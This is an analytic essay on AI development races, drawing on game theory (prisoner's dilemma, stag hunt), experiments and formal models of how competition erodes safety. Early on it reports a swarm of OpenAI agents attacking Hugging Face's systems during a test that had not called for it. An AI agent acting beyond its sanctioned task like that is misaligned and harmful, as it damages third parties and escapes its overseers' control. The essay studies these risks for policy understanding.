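# Why societies keep developing technologies they fear: races, collective action and voluntary restraint in AI

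## The question and the terms it needs

People have often kept developing a technology after concluding that it could do enormous harm. Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb dreaded it, and the heads of the leading AI companies now warn that their own work could end in catastrophe. At other times a whole field has held back from building something it could have built. Economists, game theorists and historians have tried to explain why societies do one or the other. The explanation matters because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

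AI is the clearest current case. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published his second essay in three months calling for AI development to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI was passing human abilities "in domain after domain" and that the industry had to go slowly enough to get through safely. Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender control of the future to it. In the same post they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Anthropic had released a new flagship model three weeks before Amodei's essay. Earlier in November an outside group had found that the company was developing its systems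 twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

The warnings go back several years. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement, issued by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June 2025 Amodei asked for a federal disclosure standard, arguing that companies' incentive to be open might change as their models grew more powerful, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to wield it. By June he wanted mandatory testing and a government able to block dangerous models,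 according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. In September some of Anthropic's own researchers said AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei's first essay on pacing followed only days later, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. Altman agreed with the essay, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right", as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported. Employees of the frontier companies signed their own statement that year.

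### Who is building, and how close together they stand

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) put the number of frontier developers at roughly five in June. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would fit that count. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have recently taken turns having the most capable model.

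The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 23 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on the index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with another Anthropic model at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). All three companies released new flagships between 9 and 18 November (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers trail by about six or seven months, and would trail by 13 or 14 if they could not follow closely behind American work.

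These gaps determine how much of its lead a company gives up by being cautious. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

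### The basic terms

A collective action problem is a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. If the front row at a seated concert stands up to see better, the rows behind have to stand too, and soon everyone has roughly the same view as before but is less comfortable. Nobody can fix this by sitting down alone. The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model in game theory, reduces this problem to two players.

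An externality is a harm that someone's action causes to other people. A smoky stove warms its owner, but the neighbors breathe some of the smoke. AI has already produced small examples. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test that had not called for it. Amodei (2026) grants in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the economic damage was minimal, but it fell on a company other than the one running the test.

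A race is a contest in which each party gains more by arriving before its rivals. When two bakers are fitting out shops on the same new street, both know that the first to open will win the regulars, so each is tempted to skip the final wiring check. Many races do no harm and can benefit others, as when customers get bread sooner. But if both bakers skip the check, their race becomes a collective action problem, because neither gains an advantage over the other and both have a shop that may burn down.

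Voluntary restraint means slowing, limiting or stopping one's own work when no outside body can compel it, as when one household lets its lawn go brown in a dry summer while its neighbours keep their sprinklers running. A common rule is an enforceable limit that binds every competitor at once, such as a hosepipe ban with fines. The household loses its lawn either way, but the reservoir has little chance of lasting until autumn without the ban.

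In the argument over AI, racing means developing as fast as possible, and pacing means deliberately going slower so that safety work can keep up. A pause is a temporary stop to a stated activity, such as one training run, and a moratorium is a pause that a whole field or several states agree to observe.

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and people do less and less of it. Each generation of models then speeds up work on the next, which is why Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to build a successor.

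### Four explanations

The first explanation is that developers are caught in a race none of them wants. Each would prefer to go more slowly and safely, but a developer that slows down alone falls behind, and the danger remains because the others continue. OpenAI describes its own position in nearly the same way. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and it complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies work to comparable standards. If this explanation is right, a person can warn about a technology while building it and not be a hypocrite. The explanation is also very convenient, since any competitor in any industry can claim that the others leave it no choice.

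People may also sincerely disagree about the size of the danger or the benefit. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred can agree that "AI could end in catastrophe" as sincerely as someone who puts it at one in two. Amodei thinks the odds are not fixed and that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he also worries about the people who would die because of a delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Others doubt that the danger is near at all. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in real work, and finds that performance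 far behind forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Anyone who accepts his reading has much less reason to stop developing AI.

People can also disagree about when to slow down. Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023 but still thinks slowing down "made little sense back then". In his view, the models were too weak to show the faults that safety researchers needed to study, and he compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

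A less charitable explanation is private gain at others' expense. Shareholders and executives collect the profits of a faster pace while the whole public bears the risk, so a developer can fully believe the warning and still profit from racing. Anthropic went public in November 2026 in the largest initial offering in history, less than two weeks before the second essay appeared. Quartz had already read the January essay as partly a "positioning statement". Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, is aware of the charge that such warnings protect a market position but does not believe it, and sees a man who feels obliged to describe what is coming. Readers cannot determine a writer's motive from an essay's prose, which is a good reason to look for a test that does not depend on motive.

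The last of these is the belief that the technology will arrive anyway. On this view, a careful developer who declines to build it only changes who does. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz reads Amodei's January essay as "saying flat out that others will go ahead regardless". This belief resembles the trap, except that a developer in a trap thinks a rule could let everyone out, while a fatalist thinks no rule would hold.

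Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues against the fatalist view. She lists valuable technologies, including human cloning and nuclear energy, whose progress or uptake seems to her drastically slower than it could have been because people worried about safety or ethics. She also suspects that fatalism comes from a bad mental habit of treating any pressure at all as irresistible and any delay that isn't permanent as worthless. Her list shows that technological progress is not always inevitable, but it doesn't show that AI, with several rich companies only months apart in developing it, will be slowed as cloning was.

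One person can hold more than one of these explanations. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" is the fatalist's reason. He calls it undesirable partly because of the benefits he expects from AI and partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build it first, which is the race explanation applied to governments.

### A test, and where it fails

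One way to separate the explanations is to ask whether a developer would support an enforced rule that slows everyone down. A developer in a trap likes that outcome best, a race second, and slowing down alone least. It races only because no such rule exists, so it should welcome a law that creates one. A developer that doubts the danger, or profits from a risk that others carry, prefers the race and should oppose the law.

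| Explanation | What the developer believes | Expected response to a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trap | The danger is real, and slowing alone achieves little | Welcomes it and wants it enforced |
| Honest disagreement | The danger is small, or the benefit outweighs it | Opposes it as a needless cost |
| Private gain | Others will bear most of the harm | Opposes it as a loss of profit |
| Inevitability | Someone will build the technology under any rule | Expects it to fail and to burden only the careful |

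The answer depends on the rule. Amodei meets the test for pacing, because he wants the US government to have the power to halt development of models too powerful to contain, but not for a general moratorium, which he opposes. OpenAI's position is harder to classify. Altman and Brockman ask for shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they give governments no specific role and do not say who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. Unless someone can enforce these standards, following them would still be voluntary restraint, even if every company adopted them.

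The test also fails to separate a company that sincerely expects no harm from one that gains by shifting risk onto others, since both oppose the rule. Whether they accept liability for damage helps to tell them apart. The first gives up little by agreeing to pay for any harm it causes through carelessness, while the second has a strong reason to resist. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and endorses, Amodei says that obeying an AI law should not shield a company from existing liability. This check is weaker for the largest disasters, because the damage could exceed what a company can pay.

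A bigger weakness is that the ranking left out the outcome in which the rivals slow down and the developer does not, or slows down less. A leading firm may welcome a rule because it hampers the others. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, makes this charge in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unfriendly account of Amodei's second essay. In his view, rules suited to companies that can afford large legal teams let incumbents write the terms and keep newcomers out. Another critic in the same piece thinks the reverse, that Anthropic has fallen behind and wants the law to make its competitors wait. A firm would support the rule in either case, and also if it were caught in the trap, so its support alone does not show which explanation is right. The details of a rule are better evidence. Costly paperwork favours large firms over small ones, whereas a wait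 of 60 to 90 days would use up much of a lead that is only a few months long, and Anthropic held the top score on Epoch's index when Amodei proposed the wait.

A chief executive who calls for a law that nobody expects to pass also runs little risk of having to live under it. That was the situation in September, when Donald Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Democratic victories in the November midterm elections made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times, so the same request is now stronger evidence of sincerity. What a company gives up before any law exists is stronger evidence still, though outsiders will struggle to tell a deliberate sacrifice from an unplanned delay.

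Opposition can also mislead, because a developer in a genuine trap might fight a national law that leaves foreign rivals free. To that developer, such a law looks much like slowing down alone. Amodei accepts this logic up to a point. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he argues that democracies can slow only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects that keep going will pull ahead. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer.

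## When caution loses: the basic games and how people play them

A developer caught in a race it does not want may need an enforced rule to get out, or only some assurance about what the others are doing. Which it needs depends on how much it would gain by racing while the others hold back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for each case.

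### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story in which the police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. Two AI developers in this position each do better by racing, whether or not the other races, yet both would be better off if neither raced.

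In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares gets nothing. Each wants to do whatever the other does, and both would rather have the stag.

The games differ in how they rank four payoffs. R is what each player gets if both go slowly, and P is what each gets if both race. When only one races, the racer gets T and the slow player gets S. A prisoner's dilemma has T > R > P > S. In a stag hunt, R is larger than T, so a player does best to go slowly if the rival does. P is still larger than S, so a player does best to race if the rival races.

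Whether an agreement needs an enforcer depends on whether R or T is larger. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is larger, so each player gains by breaking the agreement even when certain that the other will keep it. In a stag hunt, R is larger, so the agreement holds without an enforcer if each player trusts the other to keep it. OpenAI's call for shared standards names nobody to enforce them, which would be a fatal gap in a prisoner's dilemma but a much smaller one in a stag hunt.

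Players who meet repeatedly can often cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish a betrayal in the next round. This threat is less effective in a race for one decisive prize, because a winner that is far enough ahead can no longer be punished.

### A worked example

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, and each chooses between going slowly and racing. If both go slowly, they split the prize and the chance of catastrophe is 5%. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10, and the chance of catastrophe is 25%. If both race, they again split the prize, but the chance of catastrophe is 35%. In a catastrophe, neither developer gets any of the prize, and each loses a further L. L is in the same units as the prize, so L = 100 is a loss equal to the whole prize. These numbers are invented.

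The average payoffs, weighted by how likely each outcome is, are:

- Both go slowly (R): 0.95 × 50 − 0.05L = 47.5 − 0.05L
- Racing against a slow rival (T): 0.75 × 90 − 0.25L = 67.5 − 0.25L
- Both race (P): 0.65 × 50 − 0.35L = 32.5 − 0.35L
- Going slowly against a racing rival (S): 0.75 × 10 − 0.25L = 7.5 − 0.25L

Against a slow rival, racing adds 20 to the expected prize and 20 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The gain exceeds the added expected loss of 0.2L only while L is below 100. Against a racing rival, racing adds 25 to the expected prize and only 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, so the gain exceeds the added loss until L reaches 250. The second threshold is higher because a rival who races has already created most of the danger, so restraint reduces it by less.

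| L | Both slow | Racing against a slow rival | Slow against a racing rival | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 55 | −5 | 15 | Race, whatever the rival does (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 150 | 40 | 30 | −30 | −20 | Copy the rival (stag hunt) |
| 300 | 32.5 | −7.5 | −67.5 | −72.5 | Go slowly, whatever the rival does |

At L = 50, two sensible developers race and get 15 each, when they could have had 45 each by both going slowly. At L = 300, each would go slowly without any agreement. Trust matters in the middle range. At L = 150, a developer does better by going slowly if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. At L = 110 it would have to be about 88% sure, and at L = 200 a 20% chance is enough. Inspections or open communication could supply that confidence without fines. Below L = 100 they would achieve nothing, because a developer would do better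 by racing even if it were certain that its rival was going slowly.

Neither developer knows L or the chance of catastrophe, so each acts on its own estimates. If L is again 150, but one developer believes it is unusually careful and that racing alone would carry a 15% risk instead of 25%, it expects a payoff of 54 from racing against a slow rival and 40 from going slowly. It therefore races even if it fully trusts its rival to go slowly.

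One such optimist can be enough to start a race. If the first developer thinks L is 50, it will race whatever the other does. A second developer who thinks L is 150 does best by matching the first, so it will race too, and the chance of catastrophe will be the full 35%. If the second developer instead thinks L is 300, it will go slowly and give up most of the prize, but the chance of catastrophe will still be 25%.

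L also covers only what a developer itself would lose. It includes harm to others only if the developer cares about them or a law makes the developer pay for that harm.

### Is AI development an arms race?

Many people describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. *Who's Driving?* (2025) warned that without intervention, the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can) may become one in which reckless acceleration beats measured progress. Abraham, Kavner and Moon used the term in the title of their report for the research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

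In her 2022 essay on slowing down AI, Grace disputes this description by changing one assumption at a time. She starts with an arms race in which weapons cost one unit and the better-armed side takes everything the other owns, worth ten. Building is always the better choice in that game. In her second game, the "suicide race", both sides lose everything if either one builds. Neither side ever gains by building. Even if the other has already started, building only adds the cost of the weapons to a total loss.

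Her third game, which sets the chance of destruction at 50%, is a stag hunt. A side that builds alone expects to lose one unit, so it should hold back if its rival does. Against a rival who builds, it expects to lose six units by building and ten by holding back, so it should build. With her payoffs, the game becomes an ordinary arms race when the chance of destruction is below 45%, and a suicide race when it is above 90%. Those thresholds are very high, mainly because her game treats extinction as no worse than conquest. Grace admits that she made up the parameters, and claims only that nobody should assume an arms race without checking them.

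In a separate model where players divide their effort between safety and speed, she finds a case where maximum caution is best even against a rival who races at full speed. This is because half of the cautious side's safety work also protects the rival's system, and the rival is likely to finish first. The result depends heavily on the rival using that work.

In TIME in 2023, Grace gave a simpler reason why the comparison fails. One side can win an ordinary arms race, but in this one "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully. But one person thinks that the ice may break if anyone sprints, and that someone else, Bob, might sprint, so it would be better to sprint first and more carefully than Bob.

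AI companies are plainly racing, but *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026) argues that this doesn't mean racing is in their interest. Chess champions might play furious chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, and they would be making a mistake. Developers cite the race to justify risks to other people and to explain why there is no point in asking rivals to slow down. Both justifications depend on racing being in the racers' interest.

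*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, turns the argument into a formula. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, D the size of the loss if the winner loses control, and q the chance that this happens. If neither side builds, both get zero. Building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, so it beats mutual restraint only while q is below W / (W + D). This threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, according to the essay, so they would be in a stag hunt on modest assumptions about how bad the catastrophe is.

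The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence offers no model for AI. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and its rival knows that it could fire back. But safety advocates believe that building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. If one side kept its promise while the other cheated and kept control of what it built, the first would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash therefore thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above half. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related argument in 2024, writing that any arms-control arrangement for superintelligence would be "extremely unstable" because the side that broke out first could gain a permanent advantage.

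The formula answers Ash's figure of one half, but his worry still applies in another way. The formula does not include how bad it is to lose the race, and the essay is right that this cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does change how much trust the stag hunt requires. Suppose losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and has a 20% chance of happening. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back once it is about 44% confident that its rival will. If losing the race is three times as bad, the side needs to be about 62% confident. An agreement is possible in both cases, but fear that the rival will cheat makes it harder to reach.

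A more serious reply is that each side may expect to win safely. *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that the game stays a prisoner's dilemma as long as both players believe they can race and win, whether or not they are right. When a fishery is collapsing, every crew eventually learns that overfishing leaves them worse off. AI developers may not learn the same about racing in time, so evidence and persuasion would have to change their beliefs.

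The person deciding may also value the prize more than anyone else does. A commenter on the philosophy teacher's essay points out that, for an individual leader, getting superintelligence soon could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who values winning that highly might accept a high chance of doom and still be acting in his own interest.

Both the worked example and the formula assume that racing makes the world more dangerous whoever does it. Many developers don't believe this about their own racing. A company that thinks it can keep its own system under control, and doubts that its competitors can, will see winning as a safety measure. In Grace's essay an imagined opponent argues much the same, and adds that the other side may have worse values and ignore any safety research it is given. Grace's runner on the ice reasons this way about Bob, and Bob can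 reason the same way about the runner, although they can't both be the more careful one.

On balance, Grace and the philosophy teacher are right that a visible race does not establish a prisoner's dilemma, and people who say restraint is irrational should support that claim with numbers. But this does not show that the companies are in a stag hunt, which depends on private estimates of the danger that nobody has measured. A chief executive's public estimate of the chance of doom may be for the whole industry rather than for his own company. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find the same dependence on perceived danger in a model of two rival states.

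### An AI race with real players

Experiments can at least show whether people behave as these games predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, matched online participants in pairs and told them that each represented a company in a technological race. In each round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the rival chose. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

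Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to £5. The main analysis covers 338 people.

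The researchers registered two hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose their predictions after seeing the data. The results supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90% played no more safely than people facing 60%, with both groups choosing Unsafe 56% of the time. A test of each person's appetite for gambling also did not predict who would play Unsafe. A group facing a maximum risk of 10%, added later, played Unsafe 64% of the time. That comparison is shaky, because about 69% of the 10% group were from South Africa, against 23% of the 60% group, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for nationality and other traits.

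The figure of 56% at the highest risk is striking given the expected payoffs. Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe with a 90% maximum risk could expect about 7. The researchers also built an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the model's main setting, Unsafe play falls from 98% at a maximum risk of 60% to 2% at 90%. Real participants showed no such drop, and the model came close to their behaviour only when Fernández Domingos and Han added a lot of random noise.

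After their predictions failed, they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their opponent did. In one version of the analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Many people similarly copy the other player's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis excluded players' first moves (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was the opposite. The researchers describe these effects as exploratory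 and warn against interpreting them as causal, since every move depends on the whole history of the race. Researchers would need to predict the effects in advance and confirm them in a new experiment before anyone could rely on them.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time, and people chose it 56% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average, but no model reproduced the variety of human play. The researchers found eleven common patterns in those five rounds, which covered about 87% of the players. People showed all eleven patterns, while the two Claude models fell almost entirely into two.

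Telling a model that its company's executive was a risk-taker instead of a cautious person raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers ran their full comprehension test on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. These results are weak evidence of how people or companies would behave, and are more useful as a warning to anyone who plans to replace human participants with language models.

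*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 written dilemmas, including military and medical ones, each built on one of six simple games. On average, the models chose the action that was best for both sides together in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of stag hunts. Models differed widely in the prisoner's dilemmas, where Claude 4.5 Opus chose that action 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. The stag hunt average is more surprising, because a model gives up nothing there by cooperating with a partner who cooperates too. Changing the game to help the players cooperate, for example by adding a mediator, improved results by up to 31%.

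### When everyone shares the loss

In the AI race experiment, a reckless winner endangered only its own earnings. Older experiments on climate change come closer to simulating a catastrophe that hits everyone. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. Over ten rounds, each could pay up to €4 a round into a common fund. If the group raised €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone risked losing all their remaining money, with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10% depending on the group.

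A fair share was €20. With a 90% risk, a student who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20, while one who paid nothing in a failing group could expect to keep €4. Even so, only half of the ten groups reached the target. One group in ten reached it with a 50% risk, and none did with a 10% risk. The size of the danger changed behaviour a great deal, as the worked example would predict. The failures at 90% are discouraging because everyone in those groups had good reason to save the money they lost.

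Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether people still cooperate when, unlike those students, they don't know exactly how much is enough. Groups of ten could announce pledges before they contributed. When everyone knew that 150 contributions would prevent the catastrophe, most groups prevented it, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed.

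The explanation is that uncertainty about the threshold reduces what one person's contribution can achieve. If the threshold is known and the others are doing their part, anyone who holds back causes the catastrophe for the whole group, including himself. If the threshold could be anywhere across a range of 100, one more contribution lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. Contributing is then worthwhile if a person counts the benefit to all ten players, but often not if he counts only his own. The uncertainty turns a game in which trust is enough back into a prisoner's dilemma.

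This is bad news for restraint in AI, where nobody knows how capable a system can become before people lose control of it. Groups that did not know the threshold failed even when they could make pledges, so better communication between developers might not be enough either. The comparison is imperfect because there are only about five frontier developers, and one that slows down could change the total danger by far more than one percentage point. A developer that sees this has a stronger selfish reason to hold back than a student in a group of ten.

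None of these experiments tests the part of the worked example that matters most for catastrophe. In the AI race game, a player who had a setback lost only the prize and their other winnings from the race, which corresponds to L = 0, and the rival was unaffected. Milinski's groups did share their loss, but nobody in them was competing to finish first. With only a few pounds or euros at stake, participants may also have been playing for fun or out of curiosity. Larger stakes could make people more careful, but they would raise the value of winning as well as the loss from a disaster, and these experiments can't show which effect is stronger. The players were also individuals, with no investors or boards to answer to. Researchers could test the middle range by giving both players money beforehand, letting them race for a smaller prize, and taking everything back from both if either one caused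 a disaster by being reckless.

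## How a race reduces safety: the formal models

In the two-player games, each side either raced or went slowly, and each combination of choices had a fixed chance of catastrophe. Those games don't explain how competition makes a technology more dangerous. Developers may cut back on precautions to save time. They may also keep up their safety work but build more capable systems faster than anyone learns to control them. Economists and philosophers have modelled both possibilities, and their results differ on whether it helps when rivals know more about each other.

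### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on or disputes. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

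The maximum ability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 10, a team gains one point by dropping every precaution, while abilities can differ by up to ten points. If μ is 0.5, dropping every precaution is enough to beat a fully careful rival, however skilled.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

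Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research at the time, because developers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Now let one of n teams cut its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so overtaking a rival is worth the difference, se. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, which happens one time in n, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. That makes the expected cost ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

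s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if μ is at least en. Doubling the number of teams halves safety, and so does doubling enmity. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose recklessness causes the disaster, but the gain from cutting a corner is as large as before.

Teams choose their safety levels differently once they know about capabilities. If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses safety s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The best team always wins, with safety Δ/e, again up to 1, so it takes more risk when its lead is small.

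The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, danger generally rises with the number of teams, with enmity and with knowledge. Knowing nothing about capabilities is never more dangerous than knowing something, but the other patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, having more teams can be safer. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. When μ and enmity are both low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability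 than knowing only their own. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% when they know everyone's capability and 56% when they know only their own.

Enmity is the easiest of these to change on purpose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. Losing then hurts less, because the winner keeps less. If firms pledge half, and value the donated money as highly as money they keep, the effective enmity halves. For five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, that would cut the chance of disaster in the table from 60% to 20%. The difficulty is collecting the money, because a firm that had just won the race might be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

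### When knowing more helps

The finding about information rests on two strong assumptions: that even the smallest lead wins the whole race, and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the first assumption with a model in which a lead makes winning more likely but doesn't guarantee it. They call a race more decisive when a small lead raises the chance of winning by more, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

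*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary version of this work, explains the role of information most clearly. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, because cutting corners would probably not change who wins, while rivals who learn that they are close cut more corners. The second effect is larger in a very decisive race, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, which is the limiting case. In a noisier race the first effect is larger, and the race is often safer when everyone knows where they stand.

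In the draft, the losers' systems can also cause harm, which makes the race more dangerous. Losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take the fewest precautions. Each team can also take fewer precautions itself by relying on the others' to keep the overall risk down.

It is uncertain which case fits AI. The recent changes of leader suggest that a small lead has not decided much so far. Recursive self-improvement could make the race far more decisive, and so make it more dangerous for developers to know that a rival is close.

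### When recklessness pays

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams work out their best strategy, whereas Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume that developers copy whoever is doing well. In their model, unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones (s is now a speed), but a developer that is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

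In a short race, where the final prize is much larger than any income along the way, developers who are all unsafe reach the prize s times sooner but keep it only with probability 1 − p. They would all do better by being safe if s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is above 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour spreads only if p is higher still, above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 comes from how developers split the prize. An unsafe developer takes all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Against an even mix of rivals, the unsafe developer therefore wins three times as much on average, before allowing for speed and setbacks.

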